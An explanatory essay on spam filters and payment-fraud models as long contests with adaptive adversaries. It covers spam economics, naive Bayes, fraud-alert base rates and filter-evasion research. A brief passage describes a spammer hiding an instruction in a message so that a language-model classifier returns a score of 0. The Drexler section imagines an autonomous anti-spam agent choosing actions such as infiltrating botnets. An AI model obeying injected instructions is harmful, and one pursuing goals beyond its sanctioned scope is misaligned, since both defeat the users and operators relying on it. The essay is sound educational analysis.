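# Spam filtering and payment fraud detection as long contests with adaptive adversaries

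## Email filters, card-fraud models and the question asked of them

Spam filtering automatically separates unwanted bulk email from the mail people want. Payment fraud detection sorts card payments in a similar way. A bank's computers examine each payment while the customer waits, and the bank refuses those that look like theft. Email providers and banks have run such systems since the 1990s. Both face adaptive adversaries, people who observe what a defence blocks and change their methods in response.

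### Why spam pays

Spam is profitable when the chance that a message leads to a sale, multiplied by the profit on that sale, exceeds the cost of sending the message. The same is true of advertising by post, but letters cost much more to send. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives an average response rate of 2.15% for direct mail and a cost of at least $250 per thousand letters. At that minimum price, each reply costs about $12. Because email costs so little to send, spam can be profitable with a far lower response rate.

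To find out how few people respond to spam, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). They ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers, and they rewrote the links in some of the spam to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One copy imitated an online pharmacy. It took no payment details, so the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale. Over 26 days, the infected computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages. An estimated 82.7 million reached a mail server, 10,522 led to a visit, and 28 led to a sale, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages.

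Those 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Since the researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, they put the revenue of the whole pharmacy campaign at roughly $7,000 a day. Whether the campaign was profitable depended on who sent the spam. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, while a sender who kept half of each sale, a typical commission, would have earned only about $4 per million. Anyone paying that rate would have lost heavily, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, on machines that cost them little more than programmers' time. They also warned against applying their rates to any other campaign, and the figures are now 18 years old. The same basic calculation still applies, though. Margins can be thin enough for a good filter to turn a profit into a loss, and sending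 is cheap enough for a spammer to respond by sending more.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in costs to others for each dollar of spam revenue. Rao and Reiley thought the damage would have been much greater without private spending on anti-spam technology.

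### From sender to inbox

An email travels from the sender's mail server to the recipient's provider, which has two chances to stop it. The provider's server can refuse the connection, for instance because the sending machine is on a list of known spam sources. Or it can accept the message, examine it, and place it in the inbox or the junk folder. Recipients sometimes correct the result by marking an inbox message as spam or moving a message out of the junk folder.

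Providers divide the work between these stages differently. In the Storm experiment, Hotmail rejected most of the spam at the server, while Gmail accepted a good share of it and then filed it as junk. The researchers had added test accounts to the spammers' address lists. About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages sent to the Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' university department, on slightly permissive settings, let through about 131 in 100,000. Kanich and colleagues said that one campaign over a few weeks is no basis for ranking the products, but the results show how much spam a filter could already remove in 2008 before anyone saw it.

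### From checkout to chargeback

Suppose a customer buys a €60 pair of shoes from an online shop. The shop is the merchant, its bank is the acquirer, and the customer's bank is the issuer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks. According to *How CAS Works*, the U.S. Treasury's description of the federal government's card-acceptance service, a request goes from the merchant to the acquirer and through the network to the issuer, and an approval or refusal comes back to the merchant. The industry calls this step authorisation.

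A fraud model matters most when the card issuer decides whether to approve a purchase. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, the issuer checks the account, the card's status and its own risk rules before it replies. Those rules can take a fraud score into account. Merchants and card networks often compute their own scores, so several models may score one purchase.

An approval does not yet move any money. The banks next exchange information about the transaction, which is called clearing, and then exchange the money, which is called settlement (Herbst-Murphy, 2013, *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*).

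The payment can still be reversed. Suppose the cardholder finds the shoes on her statement three weeks later and knows she never ordered them. She complains to her bank, which files a dispute with the acquirer. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a guide from a company that handles disputes for merchants, describes what happens next. The cost of the transaction comes out of the merchant's account, and the merchant may submit evidence that the sale was genuine. If the two sides still disagree, Visa decides who bears the loss. Visa's official term is now "dispute", but banks and merchants still call the reversed payment a chargeback.

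The issuer has to approve or decline a payment while the customer waits, but it may discover a mistake only when the cardholder complains, and some cardholders never read their statements. This makes fraud models harder to build, as does the fact that a chargeback doesn't prove fraud. Verifi's *Getting Up to Date* lists other reasons for chargebacks, including a merchant's failure to obtain authorisation and its acceptance of an expired card.

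### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Spam filters and fraud models are both classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Engineers build them from past cases, each with a label recording whether it was judged to be spam or fraud. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new case a score, which is higher the more the case resembles the past spam or fraud. The provider blocks cases that score above a chosen threshold and lets the rest through.

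Suppose a plumber emails a customer a bill with a payment link. Swindlers often send such bills too, so the filter scores the message 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A criminal sends the same customer a forged bill, careful and polite, which scores 0.65. If the provider blocks everything above 0.90, both messages arrive, and the forgery is a missed case. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.60, both go to the junk folder and the plumber waits for his money. His bill is then a false positive, a legitimate message that the classifier blocks or flags.

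No threshold can deliver the real bill and stop the forged one, because the forgery has the lower spam score. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the engineers need a better model, which may require new examples or different information about each message. Card issuers face the same tradeoff, since a more cautious threshold stops more thieves but also turns away more honest customers. The amount a defender blocks is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, because a filter that blocked all mail would never miss a spam message.

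Both models are also scoped classifiers, meaning that each takes one kind of input, a message or a payment, and does nothing except return a score or a label.

### The two contests in dates

Large-scale commercial spam began in April 1994, when two Phoenix lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, had an advertisement for their immigration services posted across Usenet, an early internet discussion network. By 1997 network managers were sharing lists of machines that sent junk mail. SpamAssassin, a free filter, appeared in April 2001, and in August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published an essay, "A Plan for Spam", that popularised filters which learn from examples. The United States passed its first national law on commercial email in December 2003. A month later Bill Gates said spam would "soon be a thing of the past". The security company IronPort counted 35 billion spam messages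 a day in June 2005 and 55 billion a day a year later. In November 2008 internet carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in San Jose whose customers' machines were, by one estimate, responsible for three quarters of the world's spam. Some monitors saw volume fall by as much as half that afternoon. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Spam still made up roughly half of all email in 2025.

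The card contest is slightly older. In 1992 HNC Software, a San Diego company, launched Falcon, which scored card payments for fraud and which many large issuers adopted. In February 2006 British banks finished replacing signatures in shops with chip cards and PINs. American card networks followed in October 2015 with a rule that made merchants without chip readers liable for some counterfeit fraud. By then much of the concern had moved to remote card fraud, in which a thief uses card details without presenting the card, as in an online purchase. European rules that took effect in September 2019 required stronger proof of identity for many electronic payments. In October 2024 Britain obliged banks to reimburse most victims of authorised payment scams, in which a swindler tricks the victim into sending the money. Both contests continue in 2026, each in its fourth decade.

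### Services, goal-pursuing systems and the question

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of an expanding collection of services. An AI service performs a bounded task on request, and a process outside the system develops and upgrades it. Drexler's chief example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the translated text. A translation system may need very broad knowledge to do this well, but it doesn't need to plan for the future of the world or be able to redesign itself.

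Drexler gives practical reasons for separating development from use. A developer can pool experience from every deployed copy of a system, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, and can use far more computing power to improve the system than any single task would justify. A product that stays fixed between releases is also easier to test before anyone relies on it.

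A spam filter receives a message and returns a score. It does not search for spammers who find a way past it. Instead, engineers notice the complaints, gather new examples, and then train, test and release a new version.

An operator could give an autonomous anti-spam agent an outcome to achieve, such as halving the spam that customers receive by the end of the year, and let it choose how. The agent might retrain the filter, but it might also open decoy accounts, infiltrate a botnet, or press a hosting company to disconnect a client. People have done all of these things to fight spam, as the Storm infiltration and the McColo shutdown show, but people also chose to do them. The agent would be a goal-pursuing system, an AI system that chooses its own sequence of actions in the world to bring about an outcome. The service and the agent therefore differ in who selects the next move, not in how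 clever the software is. Not every system that people call an agent is a goal-pursuing system in this sense. Drexler counts stable agents with bounded tasks among the products that AI services can deliver.

The distinction matters because some writers on AI expect competition to eliminate it. They argue that a defence gives attackers extra time if people must notice an attack, agree on a response and rebuild the model, and that a system that chose its own countermeasures would avoid this delay. Once one competitor gained an advantage from such a system, the others would have to follow, even if they thought it unwise, and a general preference for bounded services would not survive. Drexler disagrees, arguing that competitive pressure gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

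Spam and card fraud offer evidence on whether services maintained by people can keep up with adaptive adversaries, because in both fields people have maintained narrow models for decades against opponents with money at stake. Defenders keep up if harm, relative to the volume of mail or spending, stays level or falls over the years while adversaries keep trying. They do not have to make the adversaries give up. Kanich and colleagues gave an ambiguous early answer in 2008. They wrote that spammers had adapted to each anti-spam innovation, and that the long exchange had changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the spam problem. A pessimist can read that as 15 years of effort without results, but it is also consistent with defenders having kept up.

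## The scoped classifier: how a message or a payment gets its score

A classifier scores a message or a payment by combining its features. A feature is a fact that a program can check or count, such as whether a message contains the word "money" or how many payments a card has made today. Engineers choose which features the classifier uses. Since the 1990s they have changed both the features and the way of combining them, though many of the old methods still run alongside the new ones.

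### Points for suspicious signs

The simplest method, used by SpamAssassin, is a list of hand-written rules, each worth a number of points. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, described a version with about 800 rules. One checks for the word "million" followed closely by "US dollars", a phrase typical of letters that promise the reader a share of a fortune. SpamAssassin adds up the points for every rule a message matches, and a message that scores above 5 usually counts as spam.

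Cormack printed the result for one message, which scored 10.2. The sender line had no real name (1.0 point), a link led to an address ending in .biz (2.0), and no line named a recipient (0.1). The other 7.1 points came from two public blocklists of web addresses. Both listed the link's address, which imitated Western Union's name by replacing the w with two v's. Without the blocklists, the message would have scored 3.1 and reached the inbox.

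Anyone can see why a rule-based filter blocked a message, but somebody has to decide how many points each rule is worth. Paul Graham tried writing rules for about six months. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that looking for the single word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam while flagging 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Graham also complained that nobody, including the filter's developer, knows what a point means. SpamAssassin's developers later addressed part of this problem by using machine learning to set the points.

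### Naive Bayes, with one message worked through

Graham turned to a method called naive Bayes, which replaces the programmer's judgement with counts from past mail. It is easiest to follow in odds. If three out of four messages are spam, the odds of spam are 3 to 1. The method starts with the odds for mail in general and multiplies them by one number for each word:

odds of spam, given the words = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

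The number for each word is its likelihood ratio, the share of spam messages that contain the word divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. In one of Cormack's examples, "money" appears in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones, so its ratio is 20.

If half of all incoming mail is spam, the starting odds are 1 to 1. Suppose a message contains "money", which has a ratio of 20, and "winner", which has a ratio of 10. The odds that it is spam become 1 × 20 × 10, or 200 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 200/201, or 99.5%.

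Innocent words lower the score. If the same message mentions a colleague's surname, which is 40 times as common in the recipient's legitimate mail as in her spam, the odds that it is spam fall to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A provider that blocks only above 90% would deliver it.

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words often appear together. Cormack's example is "sildenafil", the chemical name of Viagra, which mostly turns up in messages that also contain "Viagra". The second word adds little evidence, but naive Bayes still multiplies by its ratio. The resulting probabilities are often too extreme, although the method still sorts most messages correctly.

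Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so naive Bayes also gives each word a number of points, or weight, which it calculates from counts. Logistic regression, another common method, also adds up weights, but it adjusts them all together to fit past messages, so it can give less weight to words that repeat each other's evidence.

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) reported an early test of naive Bayes as a spam filter. The researchers trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk but also flagged 6.6% of the legitimate mail. They then added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 features that didn't depend on wording, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message had an attachment, and how much of the subject line was punctuation.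 In this small test, the improved filter caught 98.3% of the junk and flagged no legitimate mail. Most of the gain came from the 20 extra features, which the team had mostly thought up in one short meeting.

Graham trained his own filter on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. For each new message, it combined the spam probabilities of the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 50%. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. These results come from one man's mail, which was unusually easy to recognise. He often received messages about the programming language Lisp, which no spammer had mentioned to him, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. For this reason, Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter. SpamBayes, a filter based on his method, had been downloaded 700,000 times by the time of Bhowmick and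 Hazarika's review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016).

### Who sent it, and what a misspelt word means

When a message arrives, a filter can also look up the sending machine's reputation in a shared database. Organisations pool their reports in these databases because no single user gets enough spam to list all its sources. They also set up spam traps, which are addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence, and treat any machine that sends mail to one as a likely source of spam.

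Looking up the sender's name would be much less useful, since anyone can forge it. Cormack compared the sender's address on an email to the return address on an envelope. By 2008 several large providers had adopted ways to authenticate the sending domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Once a provider can verify the domain, it can assign that domain a reputation.

Word counts have a different weakness, because spammers can evade them by misspelling words. A filter that counts words treats "free" and "fr3e" as unrelated, so the score it has learned for "free" doesn't apply to "fr3e". It can learn "fr3e" as a new word, but only after seeing it in enough spam.

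Neural networks offer a way round this. RETVec, which Google researchers released in 2023, converts each word into a list of 256 numbers for another model to use. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *RETVec*) trained it on pairs of words to make it resist typing errors and deliberate changes to letters. The aim is for "fr3e" to get numbers close to those for "free", so that a model that has learnt about one can recognise the other. RETVec has only about 200,000 adjustable numbers, which Google says lets engineers shrink the larger model that uses its output, 9to5Google reported.

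Google (2023) reported from its own measurements that replacing a component of Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, cut the false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the use of its specialised AI chips by 83%. The 38% gain must apply to something narrower than Gmail's protections as a whole, perhaps the text classifier alone. Google has also said that those protections together block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and a rate that high can't rise by 38%.

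Google has kept its older methods as well. When it introduced neural models built with its TensorFlow software, it said they complemented its existing models and rules and blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day. SpamAssassin likewise added a naive Bayes score to its rules. In the Western Union example, that score was 52%, close to even, and added no points to the message's total.

### From one payment to a spending profile

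A payment gives a classifier much less information than an email does. The request contains little more than the merchant, the card, the amount and the time. A €60 purchase of shoes looks the same whether the cardholder or a thief makes it, so the issuer has to compare it with the card's usual purchases.

Engineers do this by computing features from the card's history, such as its average weekly spending, its usual number of payments a day and the places where it was last used. Velocity features measure how often a card is used in a short time. If the shoe buyer normally makes two payments a day, a sixth payment on her card within ten minutes is suspicious even if the amount is ordinary.

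Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described how such features fit into a working system, based on one that their industrial partner used every day. A payment went through these steps:

- The payment terminal checked the PIN, the card's status and the available balance, and refused any request that failed.
- Simple rules blocked obvious frauds. These rules had to be fast and raise very few false alarms, so they did not use the card's history.
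- The system authorised the remaining payments and then added the features from the card's history.
- Further rules scored each payment. A realistic example gives a score of 0.95 if the previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour before.
- A trained model produced its own score from all the features together.
- Investigators received the most suspicious cases, phoned the cardholders and blocked any card that a thief had used.

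In this system the trained model ran after authorisation, so the issuer could use a high score to block the thief's next payment but not the one just scored. An issuer that wants to refuse the first payment has to compute the score while the customer waits.

The researchers' trained model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the amount is more than three times the card's average, and then classifies the payment as fraudulent or genuine. The forest combines the results of 100 trees. Fraud made up only about 0.2% of the payments in their data, so a tree trained on everything could achieve high accuracy by labeling every payment genuine. To prevent this, the researchers trained each tree on all the frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments.

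Card fraud detectors used neural networks before spam filters used naive Bayes. HNC's Falcon used one in 1992, and in 1994 Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly described another, trained on Mellon Bank transactions. By 2017, according to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, several studies had found that random forests gave the best results. More recently, payment companies have borrowed from language models. In May 2025 Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, announced a model it said was trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model turns each payment into a list of numbers, much as RETVec does with a word.

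### Why most fraud alerts are wrong

Fraud is so rare that even a good model raises mostly false alarms. In the table's example, a model screens a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 70% of the frauds and flags only 0.5% of the genuine payments. The table compares this model with a spam filter that has the same two rates but screens mail that is half spam.

| | Payments | Email |
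|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fraud or spam | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Correct alerts (70% of fraud or spam) | 700 | 350,000 |
| False alerts (0.5% of the rest) | 4,995 | 2,500 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12.3% | 99.3% |

The two classifiers are equally good at telling spam or fraud from legitimate cases. The fraud alerts are less reliable only because there are 999 genuine payments for every fraudulent one.

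The odds formula gives the same result. An alert is evidence, like a word in a message, and its likelihood ratio is 70% divided by 0.5%, or 140. That would be very strong evidence in a spam filter, where the starting odds are about even. For payments the starting odds are 1 to 999, so an alert raises them only to 140 to 999, a probability of about one in eight. For half the alerts to be correct, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.07% and still catch 70% of fraud.

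False alerts also take up investigators' time, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warned that investigators may ignore further alerts if too many are false. They assumed, in agreement with their industrial partner, that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so they judged a model by how many of the 100 cards it ranked highest were fraudulent. A model can do well on this measure even if it is poor at ranking the millions of payments that nobody will check.

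### Setting the threshold from the costs

If a bank knows what each kind of mistake costs, it can work out where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, M the cost of missing a fraud and F the cost of refusing a genuine customer. Approving the payment has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Refusing is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

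Suppose a missed fraud on the €60 shoes costs the bank the full €60, and refusing a genuine customer costs it €5 in lost fees and goodwill. The bank should then refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 5/65, or 7.7%, even if the payment is probably genuine. For a €600 purchase with the same €5 cost, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

The same costs determine whether the model in the table is worth using. If every payment is for €60, the 700 correct alerts save €42,000 and the 4,995 false ones cost about €25,000, so the bank gains even though seven out of eight alerts are wrong. But if each wrongly refused customer costs €10, the false alerts cost almost €50,000 and the bank does better without the model. A bank can measure its fraud losses fairly well, but it has to estimate how many customers start using another card after a refusal.

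Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had a practical objection to building such costs into the model's training. If a missed fraud costs much more than a false alert, the model will raise more false alerts than investigators can check. A bank that refuses payments automatically can follow the formula, but one that phones each cardholder must also consider how many calls its staff can make.

In email, losing a legitimate message is usually worse than letting a junk message through. Sahami and colleagues classified a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%. By the formula, this threshold implies that losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a junk message through. Graham thought it was about ten times as bad for most users, and his threshold of 90% implies a factor of nine. The exact threshold made little difference for most messages, because his filter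 gave them a probability close to 0 or 1. Some lost messages also matter more than others. Cormack contrasted an airline's advertising with a message from one's spouse saying to come home right away.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and those from naive Bayes often aren't. Sahami and colleagues knew this and looked at the values their filter produced before deciding that 99.9% was reasonable.

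### What "scoped" means, and a hard case

These models are scoped classifiers because they only return a score or a label and don't act on it. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, investigators decided whether to block a card. In an automatic system, people choose a fixed rule that refuses every payment scoring above the threshold.

A large language model is a harder case because it can write programs, plan a project and, given the right tools, send email or browse the web. Suppose an email provider gives such a model one message at a time and asks for a number from 0 to 1. A separate program reads the number and discards any other text. The model has no tools and keeps no memory of earlier messages.

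Used in this way, the language model is a scoped classifier. It may have far more capabilities than the task requires, but it can only return a score. A spammer might trick it into returning a score of 0 by hiding an instruction in the message. The spam would then reach the inbox, just as it would if any other filter missed it.

The provider could easily make the model unscoped by letting it decide which links to open, write to senders with questions or save notes for later, because the model would then be choosing actions. A classifier can look things up and still be scoped. SpamAssassin queries outside blocklists, but its developers fixed those queries in advance, and the answers only add points to a score.

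A very simple program can also fall outside the definition. Some mail servers use greylisting, which temporarily rejects a message so that the sender's server has to send it again, which many spammers don't bother to do. Greylisting needs no AI, but it does more than return a score because it sends a reply and delays the mail. It still isn't a goal-pursuing system, because it always takes the same step and never switches to another way of reducing spam.

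The definition limits what a model can do, but it doesn't guarantee unbiased scores. A language model could in principle give one company's advertising scores that are too low, because of a flaw in its training or because somebody tampered with it. To detect this, the provider would have to test the model on messages whose correct labels are already known.

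## The adaptive adversary: how spammers and fraudsters respond to a filter

Classifiers learn from past cases, so they lose accuracy when new messages and payments stop resembling the old ones. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct labels, and much of it would happen even if nobody ran a filter. Adversarial drift is concept drift that spammers and fraudsters cause by responding to the filter.

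### Telling an attack from a change of season

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, listed three marks of adversarial drift. Only malicious mail and payments change. The change depends on the deployed model, because adversaries study it before trying to evade it. The change is also aimed at the model's errors, so new spam that the filter still catches doesn't count as adversarial drift.

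Seasonal spam is a useful test of this definition. In *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, Tom Fawcett searched one archive's spam from 2002 for weeks in which a word appeared far more often than usual. "Christmas" surged late in the year. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in the eighteenth week, during a wave of letters asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account.

Christmas spam can make a filter less accurate, for example if "christmas" used to be a sign of mail from friends. But this is ordinary drift, because advertisers write about Christmas in December whether or not anyone filters their mail. Honest people also mention Christmas more often then, so legitimate mail changes too. The Nigerian letters are closer to adversarial drift, since only the spam changed. They were still ordinary drift if swindlers took up the story because it fooled victims, regardless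 of its effect on filters. If a swindler saves his fake parcel notices for December because he has found that the filter can't tell them from the real notices that arrive then, his timing is adversarial drift, even though the seasonal rise in parcels is not.

Honest customers cause drift in payments. A cardholder who takes a job abroad and buys her groceries there looks suspicious to a model trained on her old habits. This is ordinary drift, since no thief has changed tactics, and it mainly causes false positives.

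Retraining a spam filter on December's mail lets it handle the changes Christmas brings, because the filter doesn't affect those changes. Spammers, however, change their mail in response to the new filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) noted that standard methods for handling concept drift allow data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

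Adversarial drift is also harder to detect. Engineers can check a model's verdicts against fresh labels, but labels are slow and expensive to collect. They can instead monitor the incoming data for any change, but then harmless changes set off alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic added that an adversary who has studied the system may be able to evade the drift detector as well. They designed a detector with such an adversary in mind, and it needed labels for fewer than 6% of cases on average. However, they tested it on simulated attacks, which may have been easier to spot than real ones.

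### From broken words to borrowed computers

Early spam was easy to recognise. Fawcett recalled subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and messages addressed to "Undisclosed recipients". When email programs began to filter on such lines, and then on words like "viagra" in the text, spammers started writing "v.ia.g.ra". Some filters responded by stripping out the added punctuation and counting it as further evidence of spam.

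Spammers could also break up a word without the reader noticing. Many emails use HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which allows comments that aren't displayed. If a spammer puts a comment in the middle of "free", the recipient sees the whole word while the filter finds two meaningless fragments. Spammers could also replace a letter with its numeric HTML code, which the email program displays as the letter.

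*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reported how often spammers used these two tricks on Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. In 2003 the numeric codes appeared in 5% of the spam sent there. Legitimate senders hardly ever encode an ordinary letter, so the codes were easy to detect, and by 2004 their share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period the share of spam with broken words rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers can break a word in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

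The Hotmail counts are unusually direct evidence of the second mark of adversarial drift, since spammers dropped the trick that filters had learned to catch and made more use of the one that still worked. The counts don't show how much of this spam reached an inbox, because the 15% is a share of the spam sent and a spammer may keep using a trick that succeeds only occasionally.

Other filters look for copies of known spam. A provider computes a fingerprint, a short number derived from a message's content, for each known piece of spam and blocks later messages with the same fingerprint. Spammers responded by adding random text so that every copy had a different fingerprint. Researchers at AOL then computed several fingerprints per message, which made the random text less effective. Goodman and colleagues thought that fingerprints and learned filters worked well together, because a spammer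 who found wording that fooled the learned filter couldn't send it unchanged to a hundred million people. The spammer had to vary it enough to avoid a fingerprint match while keeping each version innocent enough to pass the learned filter.

Spammers used image spam to attack both defences at once. They put the advertisement in a picture and surrounded it with random, harmless text. Software that could read words in pictures was too slow for mail servers at the time, and probably not accurate enough. At first the messages linked to pictures on websites, so many providers blocked linked pictures. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the messages. When providers began to match the pictures themselves, spammers changed each copy slightly or cut it into pieces that the email program reassembled.

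Because spammers can disguise content in so many ways, many researchers turned to the sending machine's internet address, which is much harder to hide. Blocklists of these addresses were typically updated every hour, which gave some spammers time to send tens of millions of messages from one address before moving to the next. Others rented infected computers, for which one botnet operator charged $3 each per month. When SenderID, a scheme for authenticating the sending domain, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because anyone can register a new domain and prove they own it. The scheme still helped filters identify which senders had a good reputation.

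Spammers can easily test a large provider's filter from outside. They can open accounts at Hotmail, send themselves test messages until one gets through, and keep watching those accounts while the campaign runs. Goodman and colleagues described filtering techniques that worked well on a broad range of old mail but that spammers adapted to within a week of release.

It is less clear that spam became harder to filter. When the researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters worked. Filters did much better, however, when they were trained on fresh spam rather than on mail a few weeks old. The researchers couldn't tell whether spammers were making progress or just rotating from one trick to another.

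### Five innocent words

The message with "money" and "winner" had odds of 200 to 1, a 99.5% probability of being spam. Suppose the spammer adds five words that are common in ordinary mail, such as "meeting", and that each has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. The odds become

200 × 0.3⁵ = 200 × 0.00243 ≈ 0.49,

or about 1 to 2. The probability falls to 33%, and a provider that blocks only above 90% delivers the message. Three such words would have been enough.

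A ratio of 0.3 might mean that "meeting" appears in 3% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. As more spammers add the word, its share of spam rises. Once that share reaches 8% and engineers retrain the filter, the ratio is 0.8. If the same happens to all five words, the odds are

200 × 0.8⁵ = 200 × 0.328 ≈ 66,

and the probability is back to 98.5%. Nobody had to write a rule against the trick, because the new counts were enough. To get past the retrained filter with words of this kind, the spammer would need 14 of them. He may prefer to look for innocent words that other spammers haven't used yet.

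This recovery can harm honest senders. For example, before retraining, a genuine message containing "money" and three of the innocent words had spam odds of 20 × 0.3³, or 0.54, which is a probability of 35%. After retraining, the odds are 20 × 0.8³, or about 10, and the probability is 91%, so the provider blocks the message. The innocent words are now weaker evidence that a message is genuine because spammers have used them too. A filter with other features, such as the sender's reputation, may still deliver the message.

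### A game with costs on both sides

Each innocent word makes an advertisement slightly less persuasive, so a spammer wants to add only as many as he needs. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this choice as a game. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change he makes. The filter's owner gains from correct verdicts, loses a little from missed spam and loses much more from blocking a legitimate message. For every message the filter would block, the spammer finds the set of changes that gets it through with the smallest loss, and he makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain.

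The filter's best response to an innocent-looking message is to work out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this one. It adds up the probabilities of those originals and uses the total when estimating how likely the message is to be spam. A message that falls just below the threshold because of a few very innocent words may then look suspicious.

The assumptions are demanding. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows every detail of the filter. He also believes that the owner has not anticipated him, while the owner assumes he will choose the best possible changes. A further assumption is that nobody has tampered with the training data, an attack known as poisoning. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, studies poisoning of fraud models.

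Dalvi and colleagues proved that the game as a whole always has an equilibrium if every change to a message either costs the spammer the same fixed amount or is impossible. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Finding it requires knowing exactly how likely every message is, which no real spammer or provider knows. The researchers left open whether an equilibrium always exists for more general costs and turned to experiments.

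One experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adapted filter missed 164. A fixed filter is therefore very fragile against a spammer who knows exactly how it works. The adapted filter's success depended just as much on knowledge, because it was built with a correct description of the spammer's costs and methods.

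The researchers also let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer adding words each time. The filter's performance never settled, but alternated between two levels. In one round the spammer used the most innocent words available. The filter learned to associate them with spam, so he switched to others. Once he stopped using the old words, they became innocent again, and he returned to them. This mechanism would produce the kind of rotation that Goodman and colleagues suspected at Hotmail, though a simulation with one trick can't establish that real spammers behaved this way.

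Dalvi and colleagues presented their method as a way to speed up manual maintenance. They expected that adversarial classifiers would always need regular human intervention because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

### How many test messages a spammer needs

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could achieve if he could only send test messages and see which ones arrived. He starts with one message the filter blocks and one it passes. He then looks for a message that gets through and differs as little as possible from his ideal advertisement.

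A spammer can use a simple search to get an advertisement past a filter with few changes. He starts with a message that passes and lists every word in which it differs from the advertisement. He undoes the differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. He then tries to replace any two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and stops when no further step works. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word present, this search ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The number of test messages grows as a polynomial in the number of words, far more slowly than if he tried every combination.

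The attacker can do this without learning the filter's weights. No known method can efficiently determine, in the worst case, whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict, but the search doesn't require knowing that. If the features are continuous, the attacker can do even better and get as close as he likes to the smallest change that evades the filter.

The proofs assume that the filter is linear and doesn't change during the attack, and that the attacker knows which features it uses and can test any combination of them. The proof for the word search also assumes that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker.

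Lowd and Meek tested the search on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. Against naive Bayes, a spammer with a list of 1,000 common English words typically needed 25,000 test messages and changed 34 words. Against a maximum-entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, he needed about 10,000 test messages and changed 12 words. Across all trials, the search failed to start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against the maximum-entropy filter. The filters were unusually strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail, so a more lenient commercial filter might have been easier to evade.

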